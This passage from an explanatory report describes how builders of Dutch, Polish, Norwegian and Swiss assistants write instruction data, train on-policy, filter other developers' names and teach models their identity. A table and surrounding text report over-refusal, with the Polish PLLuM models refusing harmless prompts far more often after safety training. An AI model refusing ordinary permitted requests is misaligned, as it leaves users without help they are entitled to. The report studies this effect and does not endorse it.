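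Dutch projects show how hard it is to write instruction data by hand at scale. An early Dutch assistant, GEITje Chat, was trained on about 20,000 English conversations that GPT-3.5 had translated into Dutch. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (Vanroy, 2024) explains that such data is common because writing large numbers of conversations by hand is slow and expensive. A newer project, GPT-NL, commissioned its own examples, with one person writing each request and another the answer. Slides that GPT-NL (2026) presented in March report about 10,000 examples and a target of 15,000.

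The human-written examples contain about 3 million tokens, less than 2% of the roughly 170 million in GPT-NL's fine-tuning data. According to the slides, annotators found the work difficult, and their examples of simplifying a text were not good.

### Habits that local writers add

Human writers also follow conventions, and a model can learn those as easily as it learns GPT-4's. PLLuM's guidelines required answers in formal, high-register Polish unless the task called for something else. They also specified a short introduction before a list of ideas, a concluding summary after a comparison, and bracketed blanks for missing details such as a phone number. A Polish model could learn these familiar chatbot habits from Polish writers without training on a ChatGPT answer.

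The guidelines also told annotators writing generative tasks to avoid sensitive topics such as crime, alcohol and drugs. Instruction tuning therefore did little to make the models safe, so the project relied on preference optimization for safety. Pęzik and colleagues tested both stages on 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts that received unsafe answers, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

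| Underlying model | Developer's own assistant | PLLuM after instruction tuning | PLLuM after preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 21.9 / 0.6 | 77.6 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9 / 0.6 | 70.6 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3 / 0.4 | 70.7 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 5.2 |

The finished Polish models were much safer than the French and American assistants built on the same base models, but they refused harmless requests 5 to 15 times as often. So over-refusal in a localized model can come from the localizer's own efforts to make it safe, rather than from a foreign assistant.

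The extra refusals may not reflect Polish caution. Some prompts in the preference data came from English sets such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and the team had Llama 3.1 write safe replacements for some of that set's harmful answers. The measurements also depend on models, since Meta's Llama Guard classified the unsafe answers and one of the project's own models counted the refusals.

The choice of annotators matters most for politics and morals. In the PLLuM project, only annotators from NASK, a national research institute, saw the controversial and toxic prompts. Kocoń and colleagues write that this was meant to protect outside workers and to use people with special training. It also meant that one institution's staff decided how the model should handle Poland's most divisive subjects.

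### On-policy training in Norwegian

On-policy training keeps a translator's clumsy wording out of the answers that a model learns from, because the model writes those answers itself.

Samuel and colleagues tested the idea in Norwegian. Their procedure was:

1. Start with NorMistral 11B, a base model with continued pretraining on Norwegian text.
2. Tune it once on LIMA's 1,000 English examples, so that it learns to answer requests.
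3. Give it Norwegian translations of requests from No Robots, an English set that people wrote by hand, and have it write eight answers to each.
4. Have another model score each answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, using the original English answer as a reference.
5. Make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, then repeat with new requests.

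If r is an answer's score, the size and direction of the change depend on its advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose four of the eight answers score 7 and the other four score 5. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1, so the better answers have an advantage of 1 and the worse ones −1. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, each answer Y to a request I then contributes this to the loss:

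−A × Σₜ log P(yₜ | I, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum is the same as in instruction tuning, but Y is now the model's own text, and a negative A makes the model less likely to produce Y. An added penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

A Norwegian model tuned on translations wrote that Eurovision takes place "på en natt i mai", a literal version of "on one night in May" with a preposition that Norwegian doesn't use there. Instruction tuning makes such a phrase more likely whenever a training answer contains it. On-policy training can do so only if the model first writes the phrase itself and the answer scores well, and a model that has learned good Norwegian in pretraining will rarely write it.

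For comparison, Samuel and colleagues tuned a second copy of the same starting model on translations of the No Robots answers. Native speakers compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, following guidelines to ignore accuracy and completeness, and preferred the on-policy model. The on-policy model also won 91.8% of its comparisons with Mistral Nemo, which had served as its judge.

A judge evidently does not need to be fluent to train a fluent model. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges, whose own Norwegian scored between 39% and 84% on the study's automatic fluency scale. The resulting models all scored between 92% and 94%, and a judge's fluency barely correlated with that of the model it trained.

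Even a small amount of translated text lowered fluency. When the researchers used a Norwegian translation of the 1,000 LIMA examples in the second step, the final model's fluency was 91.0%, compared with 94.2% for the English originals. Making four passes through the English examples instead of one also lowered fluency, to 92.8%. These differences are small, but they suggest that a builder should keep even the introductory examples few and untranslated.

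The method takes more computing than instruction tuning because the model writes 1,024 answers at each training step and the judge scores all of them. It also depends on good pretraining, because it preserves the model's existing fluency but does not teach fluency. Norwegian has only about 5 million speakers, but NorMistral had already learned to write it well. A Wolof model trained on far less text might have little fluency to preserve.

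The Norwegian experiment does not show that manners or refusals stay local. The judge's instructions include a sample answer about pasta carbonara that opens with "Flotte spørsmål!" ("Great questions!"), as the English reference answer does, and that sample is scored 9 out of 10. Training could therefore reward an American habit in fluent Norwegian. The instructions also tell the judge to consider whether an answer is needlessly cautious, which might reduce over-refusal, but the researchers did not measure that effect. In Tang and Yen's experiments, some of a teacher's attitude to risk passed to students through on-policy training, although those teachers scored each token, which gave much more detailed feedback than the Norwegian judge did.

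A builder can also give local standards to the model that rates answers for preference optimization. The Swiss *Apertus* team wrote an 11-article charter drawing on values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B then rated answers to controversial prompts from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter.

On average, 97% of surveyed Swiss residents who had an opinion on an article agreed with it. But the articles are broad, and few people anywhere would object to "preventing harm" or "response quality". The survey does not show that Qwen applies the articles as a Swiss reader would.

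### Filtering names and stock refusals

A keyword filter is one of the easiest remedies to apply. The Apertus team searched requests and answers for names such as "OpenAI", "Anthropic" and "Open Assistant" to remove other developers' branding. It wanted to prevent confusion about who had made Apertus and to keep the model from drifting toward other assistants' style. The description of the filter does not include counts of identity errors with and without it, so its effect is unknown.

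A filter can miss enough examples to affect what the model learns. Suppose 5,000 answers in a dataset name OpenAI as the assistant's maker and a search finds 95% of them. The remaining 250 are about as many as the identity prompts Ai2 used to teach Tülu 3 who made it. The search could miss misspellings, transliterated names and phrases such as "the company behind GPT-4".

A developer suggested that Krutrim replace OpenAI's name with its own instead of deleting the examples that contain it. This would correct "I was created by OpenAI", but it would also turn a true statement about OpenAI releasing GPT-4 into a false one about Krutrim. To avoid this, a builder would have to separate answers in which the assistant describes itself from those that discuss the AI industry.

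Refusals are harder to find because they have no fixed wording, and a search for a stock phrase may delete a useful answer that merely opens with it. The PLLuM team used software to remove generic phrases from the answers in its preference data, and annotators could flag an answer as an unjustified refusal. The flag did not automatically exclude the answer from training, and Kocoń and colleagues do not report how many refusals annotators flagged.

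Even a perfect search of the data would remove only what is visible, and a student model can pick up an assigned identity from text that never names it. In Tang and Yen's experiments, leaving out the tokens on which two teachers differ reduced a hidden trait. However, this method requires a second, contrasting version of the teacher, which a builder who uses GPT-4 does not have.

### Teaching the model its own name

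Removing the wrong name from the instruction data leaves the model without a name, and it may then give the name of a famous assistant from its pretraining text. Builders therefore add examples that state the right name.

About 1% of PLLuM's human-written instructions concern the model's identity. A public sample of 1,278 instructions includes 68 identity instructions, on topics such as the model's name, authorship, origin and abilities. The project also included questions about the model's creators and purpose in its preference data, so both training stages cover identity.

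In Polish, identity examples have to establish the assistant's grammatical gender as well as its name, because past-tense verbs and adjectives show the speaker's gender. Under PLLuM's guidelines, answers should avoid gendered forms where possible. Otherwise, the model uses masculine forms, because the Polish word "model" is masculine, and switches to feminine ones if the user asks. If an identity example were translated from English, the translation system would choose the gender.

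A few hundred examples of the assistant identifying itself take little work to write. A builder should write them in every language that users are likely to try, because Qwen2.5's assistants gave the right name in Chinese but often a wrong one in Korean or Spanish. The examples should cover the developer as well as the name, and include leading questions such as "Are you ChatGPT?" Overdoing this training risks a different error, as with Tülu 3, which sometimes credited its own developer with other companies' models.

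Apertus also comes with a recommended system prompt that describes the model's identity and origin. The prompt is easy to change and needs no training. But Apertus has open weights, so anyone can run it without the prompt and lose that protection.

Training a model on examples that state its correct identity can fix the name it gives, but the model can still have ChatGPT's phrasing and refusals. The training also removes a clue, because outsiders can no longer tell from the model's answers about itself that another company's assistant may have supplied its data.

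### Excluding closed models' answers

Some builders exclude data for legal reasons, which may also limit inheritance. The Apertus and PLLuM teams applied different rules, with different results.

The Apertus team selects data by license. Every dataset must explicitly permit redistribution and commercial use, and the team checks the components of mixed collections separately. This excludes much data of uncertain status, but it still allows text generated by ChatGPT. The final instruction data includes almost 299,000 examples from WildChat, a suitably licensed collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The team dropped No Robots, a dataset written by hand, from its preference prompts because the dataset's license was too restrictive.

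The PLLuM team also considered which model wrote the text. They rejected Capybara-Preferences, a permissively licensed dataset, because the dataset relied on ChatGPT's dialogues, and turned down two safety collections for similar reasons. Pęzik and colleagues are cautious about distillation because of legal restrictions, long-term dependence on other developers' models and the spread of those models' biases.

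The Apertus team tested the effect of its license rule by tuning an unfinished 8-billion-parameter version of the model on the Tulu 3 instruction set, with and without the examples that failed the license check. Without them, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 53.8% to 39.1%, or from 51.3% to 25.3% under stricter scoring. The average of the other eleven tests barely changed, at about 46% both times. On questions about Switzerland, the score fell only from 59.0% to 57.9%.

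The loss is therefore concentrated in one test. Part of it may come from the filter removing examples of the expected answer format, since stricter scoring made the loss much larger. None of the tests measured whether the filtered model sounded less like ChatGPT, refused less or identified itself more reliably, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule limits inherited behavior.

The research organization TNO is building an independent Dutch model with the computing cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (TNO, *GPT‑NL*). The project's license rules are clearest for pretraining. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) released 36 billion tokens of permissively licensed Dutch text, some of it synthetically augmented. This release makes the pretraining text easier to inspect and reuse, but its license does not determine who or what wrote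 the instruction data.

A localized model trained without data from closed models can still inherit habits from open ones. Mixtral 8x22B generated some of PLLuM's synthetic questions and answers, and Llama and Qwen models generated most of the candidate answers for Apertus's preference data. The terms of these open models are permissive enough for this use, but the models are also assistants with their own phrasing, manners and refusals.

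### Which remedies address which behaviors

The table shows how far each remedy has been tested against each of the five inherited behaviors. "Tested" means researchers compared models with and without the remedy and measured the behavior itself. "Partly" means the comparison lacked a clean control, covered only some of the behavior, or used a different kind of model. "Untested" means the remedy could plausibly help, and a dash means there is little reason to expect it to.

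The table also includes three remedies from earlier sections: polishing translations, rebuilding broken tasks and choosing a different teacher.

| Remedy | Unnatural phrasing | Broken tasks | Refusals | Politeness | Mistaken identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written local data | Partly: Polish emails, without error counts | Partly: native data did better on some local tests | Partly: fewer unsafe answers in Japanese, over-refusal not measured | Partly: Persian taarof, with some answers by GPT-4 | Untested |
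| On-policy training | Tested: more fluent Norwegian | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Polishing translated answers | Partly: translation models, not assistants | — | — | Untested | — |
| Rebuilding broken tasks | Untested | Tested: better instruction-following in 50 languages | — | — | — |
| Choosing a different teacher | Partly: one native speaker rated Tagalog training data | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
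| Filtering names and stock refusals | — | — | Untested | — | Partly: an assigned identity survived removal of the name |
| Adding identity examples | — | — | — | — | Partly: Tülu 3 learned its maker but overapplied it |
| Excluding closed models' answers | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
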